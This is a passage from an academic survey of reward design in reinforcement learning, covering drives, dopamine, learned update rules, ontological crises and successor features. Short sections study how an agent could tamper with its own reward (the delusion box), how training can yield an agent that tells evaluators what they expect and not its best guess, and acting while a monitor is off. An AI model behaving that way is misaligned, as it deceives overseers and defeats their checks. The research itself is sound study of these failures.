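In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) separates signal and target differently. He treats a biological reward signal, such as a sweet taste, as evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind tries to maximise, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. Such an agent has no reason to trigger the signal artificially, because it would only mislead itself. Ordinary value learning still arrives at the right values if the signal is correct on average at every step, but it can fail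 if the signal is systematically wrong, as when the target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar.

The best reward in the hungry–thirsty experiment does not meet this condition, because it penalizes thirst, and thirst by itself does not reduce fitness. The two accounts are still compatible, because De Font-Reaulx's condition guarantees correct values eventually, while Singh and colleagues score an agent on what it achieves in a limited lifetime.

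### Drives and set points

Homeostatic theories of motivation start from needs such as hunger and thirst. They hold that an animal tries to keep its energy, water and temperature near preferred levels, called *set points*. To connect this with reinforcement learning, they define the reward for an action as the amount by which it reduces the animal's total *drive* D:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The drive D measures how far all the variables are from their set points, for example as the sum of the squared gaps. An animal that is four units short of energy and three units short of water has a drive of 16 + 9 = 25. A unit of food reduces the drive to 18, so it is worth 7, while a unit of water is worth 5. If the animal is only one unit short of energy, a unit of food is worth 1, and a second unit is worth −1.

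With a discount γ, the rewards over an endless life add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. Since the animal cannot change D₀, it maximises its return by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, all the drives in between cancel, leaving only the first minus the last. It would then make no difference how hungry the animal became along the way.

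Several drives can therefore be combined into one scalar Markov reward if the formula for D is fixed and the state includes the internal levels. Without those levels in the state, the same meal in the same place would give a reward of 7 on one visit and −1 on another. Hamidi and Deacon add that the state can also include weights that vary with context. Their objection to scalar reward concerns limits on expected risk and would apply even to an animal with a single drive.

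They also point out that homeostatic theories don't explain where the set points and the drive formula come from, beyond attributing them to evolution. The hungry–thirsty experiment is a small model of how evolution could produce them, since a search that scored only eating produced its thirst penalty.

### Separate critics for one task

Even when several needs could be combined into one reward, an agent may learn better with a separate critic for each. Dulberg and colleagues tested this in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), using simulated agents that had to keep a set of physiological variables in balance. They compared a *monolithic* agent, which learned from a single aggregate measure of success, with a *modular* agent made up of subagents that each learned to satisfy one need.

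The modular agents explored without an added exploration mechanism, were more robust when the environment changed, and coped better as the number of conflicting needs grew. Dulberg and colleagues attribute the robustness to this exploration and to more efficient representations. Separate needs could cause exploration because, as water runs low, the subagent for thirst has more reward to gain or lose, and it may steer the agent to places where the subagent for hunger would not have led it.

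This is evidence about learning. It doesn't show that a single number cannot express the goal, because the experimenters gave both kinds of agent the same overall task and judged them by how well they kept all the variables in balance.

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to tasks that already had a single score. Its method, HRA, splits the reward into parts that sum to the original and trains a critic on each part. It then adds the critics' estimates for each action and picks the action with the highest total.

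Van Seijen and colleagues first tested Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) on a ten-by-ten grid where an agent collects five fruits, placed at random among ten possible spots. The fruits can start in 252 different arrangements, which makes the value of the whole board hard to learn. HRA has a separate critic for each spot, and each critic needs to know only where the agent is and whether its spot has a fruit. With the same network, HRA clearly outperformed DQN, a standard method with a single critic. When the team removed the irrelevant inputs from each critic, HRA improved further, but DQN did worse on the same reduced network.

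They then used HRA on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate reward for each pellet, fruit and ghost. The table includes A3C, another standard method, for comparison.

| Player | Score, fixed start | Score, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C, given object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

HRA trained on about 150 million frames and A3C on 800 million. A3C also received the positions of the objects, so HRA's advantage doesn't come from avoiding having to read the screen. But splitting the reward was only one of several changes. HRA learned nearly 1,800 small critics for reaching particular places on the maps. Each critic had about a thousand states, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for the whole game. Van Seijen and colleagues also added exploration bonuses, without which HRA performed very poorly. The scores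 show how much a designer's knowledge of a game can help once the critics are separate, but they don't isolate the effect of separating them.

Adding up the critics' values can also produce bad decisions, because each critic's values are calculated as if the agent will pursue only that critic's reward from the next step on. Suppose a robot at a depot has one parcel for each of three houses, and each house is one step away along its own road. With γ at 0.9, each house's critic assigns 1 to driving there, 0.9 to waiting for a step, and 0.81 to visiting another house first, since the robot would have to come back. Summed over the three critics, driving to any house scores 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62 and waiting scores 2.7. The robot therefore waits, and because nothing has changed by the next step, it waits forever.

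This problem disappears if all the critics predict returns for the same policy, since the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. In the fruit task, van Seijen and colleagues got the best results by having every critic predict returns for an agent that moves at random. The sum of the critics' predictions is then exactly right for random movement. An agent that picks the action with the highest sum often does well in navigation tasks, but its policy is generally not optimal.

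### One reward and many dopamine signals

The best-known evidence for a single learning signal in animals comes from dopamine. De Font-Reaulx illustrates the standard account with a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The mouse's *prediction error* is the gap that a critic's usual update narrows, with V for the estimated value:

δ = r + γV(new state) − V(old state)

When a mouse hears a sound and then unexpectedly gets cheese, the prediction error is positive, and the mouse raises its estimate of the sound's value. Once the sound fully predicts the cheese, the cheese produces no error. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in roughly this pattern, and in the classic theory they all send the same number to the rest of the brain.

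Later recordings don't fit a uniform dopamine signal. Lee, Mattar and colleagues (2019) found that reward prediction error could not account for the selective responses to movement of dopamine neurons that connect to the dorsomedial striatum (DMS), a region involved in choosing actions (*Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons*). *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports that dopamine signals in the same region respond to specific visual features.

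Hamidi and Deacon cite differences of this kind as a challenge to scalar reward. But a *feature-specific* model can explain them with one scalar reward. In this model, each neuron computes an error from only some of the features that the critic uses. Suppose the critic adds up contributions from a light and from the animal's position, with no discounting. In one step, the light's contribution rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the position's falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and a reward of 0.2 arrives, which the two neurons share equally. Their errors are

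light: 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.4

position: 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1

The two neurons respond in opposite directions, but their errors add up to 0.3, the same error a single critic would have. The model also explains why dopamine neurons respond more alike when a reward arrives, because each receives a share of it. If the model is correct, the brain divides reward prediction among neurons, and the reward itself can still be one number.

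The evidence for the model is indirect. The visual signals are consistent with it, and the dorsomedial striatum already responds to visual stimuli before animals learn the task, as one would expect from the model. However, *Pre-existing visual responses* notes that these signals could come from the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, and bypass the circuit the model describes.

Differences between neurons can also arise if the brain learns a distribution of returns. An ordinary critic learns the average, so it gives the same estimate of 5 for a guaranteed reward of 5 and for an even chance of 0 or 10. A *distributional* critic keeps several estimates that differ in how strongly they respond to positive and negative errors. With an even chance of 0 or 10, an estimate that moves three times as far after a positive error as after a negative one of the same size settles at 7.5.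 An estimate with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, and one without bias settles at 5. If the reward is always 5, all of them settle at 5, so the spread between them measures how variable the reward is.

Neurons that worked this way would sometimes signal errors of opposite sign for the same reward. A reward of 6 is below 7.5 and above 2.5, so it would lower one neuron's activity and raise another's. Neuroscientists have reported such differences among dopamine neurons in mice. All the estimates still come from one scalar reward. The extra information would let an agent avoid risk, for example by choosing the action with the best result in the worst quarter of cases. Such an agent would no longer maximise expected return. The recordings alone don't show whether animals choose this way.

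*Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* (Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a result that fits less easily with a pure value signal. Dopamine neurons in rats briefly fired more when an expected reward changed in either of two ways: extra drops or a different flavour. A signal that tracks only errors about value should not respond to a new flavour unless the rat values it differently.

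The signal therefore seems to contain information about what the reward is as well as how much it is worth. But a rat can learn to predict flavour without having flavour as a goal. If it knows which food to expect, it can work out what that food is worth when its needs change. Separate signals about the state of the body would be better evidence for several rewards, and Hamidi and Deacon cite work on independent pathways that carry such signals into the dopamine system. Even then, the brain might combine the signals before it learns from them, as the drive formula does.

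### A learned update rule

In the optimal reward problem, a search chooses the reward, but people still write the learning rule. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system in which a program finds the learning rule too. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), investigated whether a search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function.

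In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the *meta-network*, takes the place of the ordinary learning rule and computes targets for the agent. Xu's paper notes on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) list what the agent produces in each situation:

- a policy, which gives the probability of each action
- an estimate of the return from each action, and an auxiliary prediction of its policy
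- a list of numbers y that depends on the observation, and another list z for each possible action

The entries in y and z have no preset meaning. The meta-network processes a short stretch of experience backwards, so that later events can affect the targets for earlier steps. Its inputs are the agent's outputs, the rewards, and the points where episodes ended. For each step, it outputs targets for the policy, y and z, and the agent changes its weights to move its outputs closer to them. The return estimate and the auxiliary prediction have their own targets.

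Suppose a robot has just turned left at a junction. The meta-network might set one target that raises the probability of turning left from 0.3 to 0.4, and another that raises the seventeenth entry of z from 0.2 to 0.5. The designers haven't assigned a meaning to that entry, but it becomes useful if the meta-network can later set better targets by reading it.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. To train it, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues use a large population of agents that all learn from the same meta-network, each in its own environment. They let the agents update several times and then measure their returns. The chain rule gives the direction in which to change the meta-network. It multiplies the effect of the meta-network's weights on an agent's weights by the effect of the agent's weights on its return. After many rounds, the researchers freeze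 the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

Scalar return still determines which update rule is learned. An agent may receive hundreds of targets at each step, but the training program keeps a change to the rule only to the extent that it raises the ordinary sum of rewards. If a delivery robot's reward does not penalize collisions, a better update rule will not add that penalty.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. Xu reports that it scored an interquartile mean of 13.86 on those games, an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. This was higher than the score of any earlier published rule. Because the rule was discovered on those games, its results elsewhere are better evidence that it generalizes. It outperformed published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and came third on the leaderboard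 of a 2021 competition for the game NetHack. A later rule, Disco103, was discovered on 103 environments. It matched Disco57 on Atari, did better on the other benchmarks, and reached human level on the survival game Crafter.

The agents' unlabelled predictions contained information that their value estimates did not. Some rose sharply before large rewards, and others predicted how random the agent's choices would soon be. When the researchers altered predictions about later steps, the targets for the current step changed considerably. The meta-network had therefore learned to build estimates from later estimates, as hand-written value-learning rules do.

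People still designed much of the system, including the agent's outputs, the general form of the update and the method for training the meta-network. The search also took a lot of computation. According to Xu, finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores.

### How far learned rules transfer

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) later followed DiscoRL's procedure for learning an update rule, but with a much smaller budget and with 16 random neural networks in place of the human-designed games. In each game, half of the reward came from agreeing with a random strategy and half from a random score for the next state. Although nobody wanted the agents to achieve these random goals, the resulting rule beat its own untrained version on all 26 games in the study, including six that people had designed.

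Gaspard also compared the rule with Disco103 and DQN on the six human-designed tasks. The table gives the average score of five agents, where higher is better.

| Task | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 189 | 441 | 389 |

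Disco103 beat DQN, a much older method, on only two of the six games. Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the games' memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million steps, while DiscoRL's Atari evaluation used 200 million. The results show that the advantage of a learned rule depends on the conditions, but they don't contradict the published benchmarks.

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, examined the internal memory of Disco103, which changes over an agent's life while the rule's weights stay frozen. Luo multiplied all the rewards in Catch, a simple game, by various constants, which leaves the goal unchanged but can ruin learning. With its memory intact, Disco103 kept at least 80% of the possible improvement over random play at every scale from a thousandth to a thousand times the original. When Luo reset the memory after each update, Disco103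 reached that level only at the original scale and above. Hand-written rules can also be sensitive to reward scale. At a thousand times the original scale, A2C, a standard method, scored 0.002 out of 1, but it scored 0.996 with a technique that rescales its value estimates.

Luo also found that an apparent advantage of Disco103 over DQN came from a difference in how much old experience the two methods stored. Agents using Disco103 recovered better than DQN after the controls in Catch were reversed, but when Luo gave DQN the same storage capacity, DQN did slightly better.

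Disco103 learned from agents that acted alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) applied it to cooperative tasks where a partner was learning at the same time. In a navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.066 during training. Luo and Li then paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner. The return was 0.119 lower than before training, so the agent by itself had become slightly worse, which was not visible in the team's single score.

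In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO, a standard method for teams, scored 18.49 with their usual partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 is a learned update rule that nobody had trained for teamwork, but agents trained with it adapted better to unfamiliar partners. They scored 9.96 and collided with those partners in about 13% of cases, compared with 28% for MAPPO agents.

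*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes an update rule designed for several learners whose interests may conflict. The rule takes only the agent's own experience and payoffs as input and, for each state, outputs one number that determines how far to shift the odds between the two available actions. It sets no separate targets for predictions, so a learned rule doesn't need DiscoRL's long lists of unlabelled numbers.

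Other researchers have language models write the update rule as a program. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the agent's network and optimiser fixed and searches over training procedures, each with its own loss function. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), the language model can edit the targets, the loss, the reward shaping and the code that processes observations, so the search can change the signal and the representation together. An engineer can read the resulting program line by line, unlike the weights of DiscoRL's meta-network.

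## Rewards defined on a picture of the world that changes

Designers write a reward function over the states of a model of the world. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain the old states, which would leave the reward function with nothing to apply to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an *ontological crisis*. An agent's *ontology* here is its model of the environment, meaning the states and objects it uses to predict what will happen.

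De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmer defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its predictions improve, but the formula for its goal refers to things that the new model doesn't contain.

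Keeping the old model would avoid the crisis but leave the agent less capable. A programmer may be unable to define the goal directly in terms of the new model, because the agent learned that model from experience and the programmer may not understand it. De Blanc therefore proposes defining the goal in terms of a simple model that people understand, then translating it into the new model.

### Translating a goal into a new model

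De Blanc's method covers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state for action x, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of the readings. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The translation uses a map φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities under that distribution. For example, if φ maps a new state to an old state with utility 1 with probability 0.5, and to an old state with utility 0 with probability 0.5, the new state's utility is 0.5.

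De Blanc chooses φ using only the structure of the two models, ignoring the names of their states. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, goes from old states to new ones. With both maps, each model should be able to simulate the other. For example, the agent can predict the effect of stepping right in the new model by translating its current state into the old model, applying the old model's prediction, and translating the result back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also agree on the sensor readings.

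De Blanc measures closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(P‖Q), which is zero when Q matches P exactly and infinite when Q rules out something that P allows. The best pair of maps minimises this sum:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The terms with T compare predictions about movement, and those with A compare predictions about readings. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the A terms, which gives matrices of incompatible sizes. The version above follows the description in words.)

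### The corridor with an extra place

In de Blanc's test case, the agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while every other place has 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

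De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that reduce the sum. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| Old place | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows where φ sends one new place. The new right end goes entirely to the old right end, so its utility is 1. The new middle place goes almost equally to old places 2 and 3, which both have utility 0, so its utility is 0. The other new places also have utility 0, so the agent still walks to the right end.

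The goal carries over to the new model because of the sensor readings. In both models, only one place gives the reading "right end". Suppose φ maps new place 5 to old place 4 with probability p. The translated model then predicts the right-end reading with probability p, while the new model predicts it with certainty. The divergence is −ln p, which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and reaches zero only at p = 1. The readings therefore determine how both ends are mapped, and the movement terms only have to match the three new interior places to the two old ones.

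The translation is less reliable for goals about the interior of the corridor. In the old corridor, place 2 is both next to the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, place 2 is next to the left end, but place 3 is two steps from the right end. If the goal had been to stand in old place 2, the translation would give new place 2 a utility of 1 and new place 3 a utility of 0.503. That is correct if the designer meant "next to the left end", but not if the designer meant "two steps from the right end". We can't tell which from the structure of the models, because both descriptions fit the same old state. De Blanc concedes a similar doubt even about the original goal, since with some stretching, the designer might have wanted the agent in the fourth place, which is now one step short of the end.

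The translation also loses information. If the agent translates the new middle place into the old model and back, the result is the middle place with probability 0.276 and each neighbouring place with probability about 0.36.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models. The search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though a better map exists. A person can check whether the result makes sense in a five-place corridor, but if a model is too large to inspect, an agent could pursue a badly translated goal without anyone noticing. The method also does not cover continuous models, steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors.

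### Concepts that carry over

Two models can make identical predictions and still have entirely different internal parts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when a concept in one model is guaranteed to be computable from the concepts in another. Their standard example is also temperature. If an observer knows the temperature of a container of gas at equilibrium, the details of one chunk of the gas reveal nothing more about another, well-separated chunk. Either chunk alone is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely.

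Wentworth and Lorell proved that a concept with both properties carries over to any model that makes the same predictions about the two chunks and fully explains how they are related. Any such model must contain all the information the chunks share, including the temperature. They also proved that no other concept has this guarantee. A rival model could use the full state of either chunk as its explanation, so the concept has to be computable from each chunk alone. The position of a single molecule fails this test because the other chunk contains no information about it. The results still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

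A goal about temperature is therefore one of the better cases for an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics. But the theorem requires the two models to agree in their predictions about the chunks, and agents often replace a model because its predictions were wrong, as in the corridor. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, and the agent still has to find it. Concepts with both properties do not exist for every pair of observations, and designers may care about things that lack these properties. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the hardest kind of crisis, in which the better model does not contain the objects people value.

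### Rewarding observations instead

A designer can avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal on observations alone, because the agent's sensors can stay the same when its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the reward signal it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, the signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the signal.

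*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a formal version of this objection by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. They imagine a *delusion box*, which lets an agent replace its observations with any others. Suppose the box can supply a reward of 1 at every step, while acting without it earns 0.8 on average, and the agent thinks the box exists with probability P. Using the box is then worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). Using the box is worth more once P exceeds about 0.83, and the agent can raise P by exploring. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs.

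Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the model the agent learns. In one example, the environment has three on/off variables that follow a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of them and gains utility by matching the third. It could overwrite its own observations, but it doesn't, because that would worsen its estimates of the hidden variable. This protection depends on the disruptions, since in a fully predictable environment an agent that had already learned the pattern would lose nothing by deluding itself.

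The remedy also brings back de Blanc's problem, because the designer has to describe the hidden variable before the agent has a model. The agent then looks for something in its model that fits the description, and if nothing fits, it fails or keeps searching. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that will match, but he offers two small examples and no general proof.

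### Rewards that the agent cannot perceive

A reward that depends on the state of the world may never show up in the agent's observations. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) asked when an agent can still learn to earn such a reward. In a simple example, an agent starts in a state worth 0.5, with two buttons and a display that never changes. One button leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that thinks both possibilities equally likely expects a return of 5 whatever it does. An agent that knew the right button would get 9.5.

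Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own estimate of it doesn't solve this. The estimate is 0.5 at every step, so the expected return is still 5. Researchers usually judge learning by *regret*, the shortfall compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. After the replacement, the better-informed agent also scores 0.5 per step, so the measured regret falls to zero even though the original agent still loses 4.5.

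Kosoy separates imperceptible rewards from unobservable ones. Someone in Dominica who donates money to fight malaria in Africa may never see the result, but it is possible to check. In the button example, the reward is unobservable because no experiment can ever reveal which button is the right one. Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to *instrumental states*, each of which specifies the probability of every future observation for every way the agent could act. If two states in a model give all the same probabilities, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

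The reward must also change continuously with these probabilities, and the reward of an even mix of two states must be the average of their rewards. Kosoy proved that every such reward function is equivalent to an experiment in which the agent follows some procedure that always ends and scores the resulting record. The expected score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

Suppose an agent has to make paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look inside, but opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. A reward for seeing paperclips would encourage the agent to open the shutter. With Kosoy's kind of reward, it would look occasionally to learn which levers work, then keep the shutter closed.

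Rewards defined on instrumental states need no translation when the agent's model changes. Any model that predicts the agent's observations determines these states, so the reward has a value in a quantum model as well as a classical one. However, the designer has to express the goal in terms of what some experiment would show. Kosoy leaves open how to convert a reward written for one model, and sees no reason why de Blanc's map should produce a valid result.

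Kosoy also proved a limit on regret, but only for an agent that sees the current state without knowing what it signifies. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which metal each ball is made of, but has to weigh some to find out which metal is heavier. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, no irreversible mistakes, and a limit on the expected length of the experiment. As the discount γ approaches 1, the average loss per step then shrinks to zero at least as fast as the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces this cube root from 0.36 to 0.10. The corresponding limit for an agent that perceives its reward is tighter, because it uses a square root, which falls from 0.21 to 0.03 over the same range.

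Instrumental states can't represent some goals that people would find reasonable. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet with its own body. If it receives no observations after its destruction, all futures in which it is destroyed are the same instrumental state, so the reward can't depend on whether the person survived. Kosoy suggests several fixes, including an outside adviser who steers the agent away from fatal mistakes, but leaves the proofs for later.

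### Rewards that are sometimes hidden

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a related setting in which the environment produces a reward at every step, but a *monitor* determines whether the agent sees it. For instance, if a human supervisor goes home, the ratings stop but the task stays the same. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can switch the monitor on but receives a penalty for doing so. The best policy is to collect the reward with the monitor off, since the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it.

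If the agent can never see the reward for even one action, no method can guarantee the best policy. In an example from Kazemipour and colleagues, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never find out which. Their algorithm first tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes the worst about the rest, so it takes the gold and misses the treasure if there is one. They proved a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs to reach the best policy under this assumption, the first such result for this setting. It also learned faster than an earlier algorithm on more than four dozen benchmarks.

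Pessimism does not help an agent choose a policy when too much of the reward is hidden. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if every policy is optimal for some reward function that the agent cannot rule out.

The person who evaluates the agent during training may also be unable to see the relevant state. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that answers questions about such states, for example whether a piece of code contains a subtle error. The training signal can depend only on what the evaluator observes. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some on harder code. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting its own best guess, unless the training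 method can favour one fully capable agent over another. If the evaluator does make mistakes during training, in a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will predict the verdict.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so this failure can happen without an ontological crisis. If the two use different variables, it may not be clear what an honest answer would be.

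### Agents that construct their own states

De Blanc and Kosoy ask what a reward means in a given model, whereas Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, ask how an agent comes to have useful states. When an agent's observations leave out something relevant, it can remember more of the past or rearrange the world so that its current observations include more of what matters. For example, a courier might sort parcels by street before leaving the depot. Harutyunyan and colleagues call this rearranging *spatial* action, following the cognitive scientist David Kirsh. Expert Tetris players do something similar when they rotate a falling piece on the screen instead of in their heads. In a well-known philosophical example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries and uses as other people use memory.

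Precup co-wrote "Reward is enough", but this paper argues that reward is "not quite enough". Sorting parcels earns a courier no reward at the time, but makes each parcel quicker to find later. If the agent's state does not record whether the parcels are in order, the critic treats the difference in results as noise, so sorting gets little credit. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that, without a Markov state, maximising reward is not enough on its own for learning intelligent behaviour. They propose a second principle, *coherence*, a drive towards a good fit between the agent and its environment.

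Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that spatial action may, and should, increase reward in the end, but they claim that reward doesn't explain why the agent does it. The learning problem they describe is real, but it doesn't establish this stronger claim. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, a penalty for thirst taught a hungry agent to drink, which it had to do before it could eat, so an ordinary scalar reward can encourage preparation too. Harutyunyan and colleagues reject a bonus for coherence because it would only add another trade-off. They also reject explanations based on the amount of computation required, because these replace one difficult optimisation problem with another. These are reasons to look for a different principle, but they don't show that a well-chosen reward would fail.

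### Complex-valued features and weights

Harutyunyan and colleagues start from a critic that estimates value by multiplying features by learned weights. They interpret the features as how the environment appears to the agent, and the weights as what the agent values. They then propose making both *complex numbers*, each of which has a size and an angle, called its *phase*. For one feature f and one weight w, with phases θ_f and θ_w, the product is

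w\*f = |w||f| [cos(θ_f − θ_w) + i sin(θ_f − θ_w)]

Here |w| and |f| are the sizes, w\* is w with the sign of its phase reversed, and i is the square root of −1. The cosine gives the real part of the value and the sine gives the imaginary part. Harutyunyan and colleagues define coherence as equal phases, and interpret the imaginary part as the agent's confusion about its environment.

Suppose the feature has a magnitude of 3 and the weight a magnitude of 2. Their product is 6 if their phases are equal, 3 + 5.2i if the phases differ by 60 degrees, and 6i, which has no real part, if they differ by 90 degrees. An agent that reduces the difference from 60 degrees to zero doubles the real part from 3 to 6 without receiving any reward. In the courier's case, sorting the parcels would bring the phases closer together, so the critic would immediately give credit for the sorting.

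The agent can achieve this by changing its weights, its features or the world itself. Because the formula treats these alike, Harutyunyan and colleagues see it as a natural way to describe Otto's notebook. They also hypothesise that coherence generalises the Markov condition, since an interaction with no imaginary part would need no memory of earlier phases. But by their formula, a difference of 180 degrees gives −6, which has no imaginary part either, so the absence of an imaginary part can't be the test of coherence by itself.

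The paper makes a philosophical argument and sketches the mathematics, leaving algorithms and experiments for later work. An ordinary value estimate predicts future reward, but it is unclear what the estimate predicts once alignment can raise it too. Harutyunyan and colleagues acknowledge that this disrupts the usual rule for updating values. The proposal also needs a new rule for choosing actions, because an agent normally picks the action with the highest value and complex numbers have no natural order. The nearest evidence they cite comes from other parts of machine learning. For example, a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, learned to match phases to the period of the task. They suspect the idea extends beyond such repeating patterns, but they have not tested this.

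## Fixed features and continued learning

Most critics use ordinary numbers for their features and weights, and a designer can estimate rewards as a weighted sum of features in the same way. Once the designer has fixed the features, the agent only has to learn the weights. This makes learning quick, but the agent cannot represent a reward or value that no choice of weights can produce.

### Successor features

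Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used weighted features to let an agent switch tasks without starting again. They write the expected reward for a step as

r = φ·w

Here φ is a list of features of the step, w is a list of weights, and φ·w is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the features count northern deliveries, southern deliveries and collisions, the weights (1, 1, −1) give the delivery robot its usual reward.

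An action's *successor features*, written ψ, are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent expects if it takes the action and then follows a particular policy. The value of the action is then

Q = ψ·w

Suppose that, at one junction, ψ is (5, 2, 1) for turning left and (3, 2, 0) for turning right. With the weights above, left is worth 6 and right is worth 5. If the firm raises the penalty for a collision to 3, left drops to 4 and right stays at 5, so the robot should now turn right, which it can work out without any more driving. The agent learns ψ with a critic's usual update, using each feature in place of the reward, and learns a new w by fitting the rewards it observes. If each feature is a separate objective, this is the same change of weights that multi-objective agents handle.

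The totals in ψ are still based on how the robot drove for the old task. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing ψ for several old policies. In each situation, the agent uses the new weights to value every action under every old policy, then takes the action with the highest value. They call this *generalised policy improvement* and prove that, with exact values, the resulting policy is at least as good as every old policy from every starting point. It is better than all of them if different old policies are best in different places.

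They also proved a limit on how much the agent still loses compared with one that has fully learned the new task. With exact values, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest size of φ) × (distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones)

If γ is 0.9, the features have size 1 or less and the distance is 0.1, the loss is at most 2, which is a fifth of the return from a reward of 1 on every step.

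In the first test, an agent crossed four rooms and picked up three kinds of object on the way to a goal. Every 20,000 steps, a new task began with different rewards for the objects, for 250 tasks in total. The agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which scored about twice as high as ordinary Q-learning. In the second test, a simulated arm practised reaching four targets and got better at reaching eight others as well. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already supplied a feature for each new task.

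### A reward that the features cannot express

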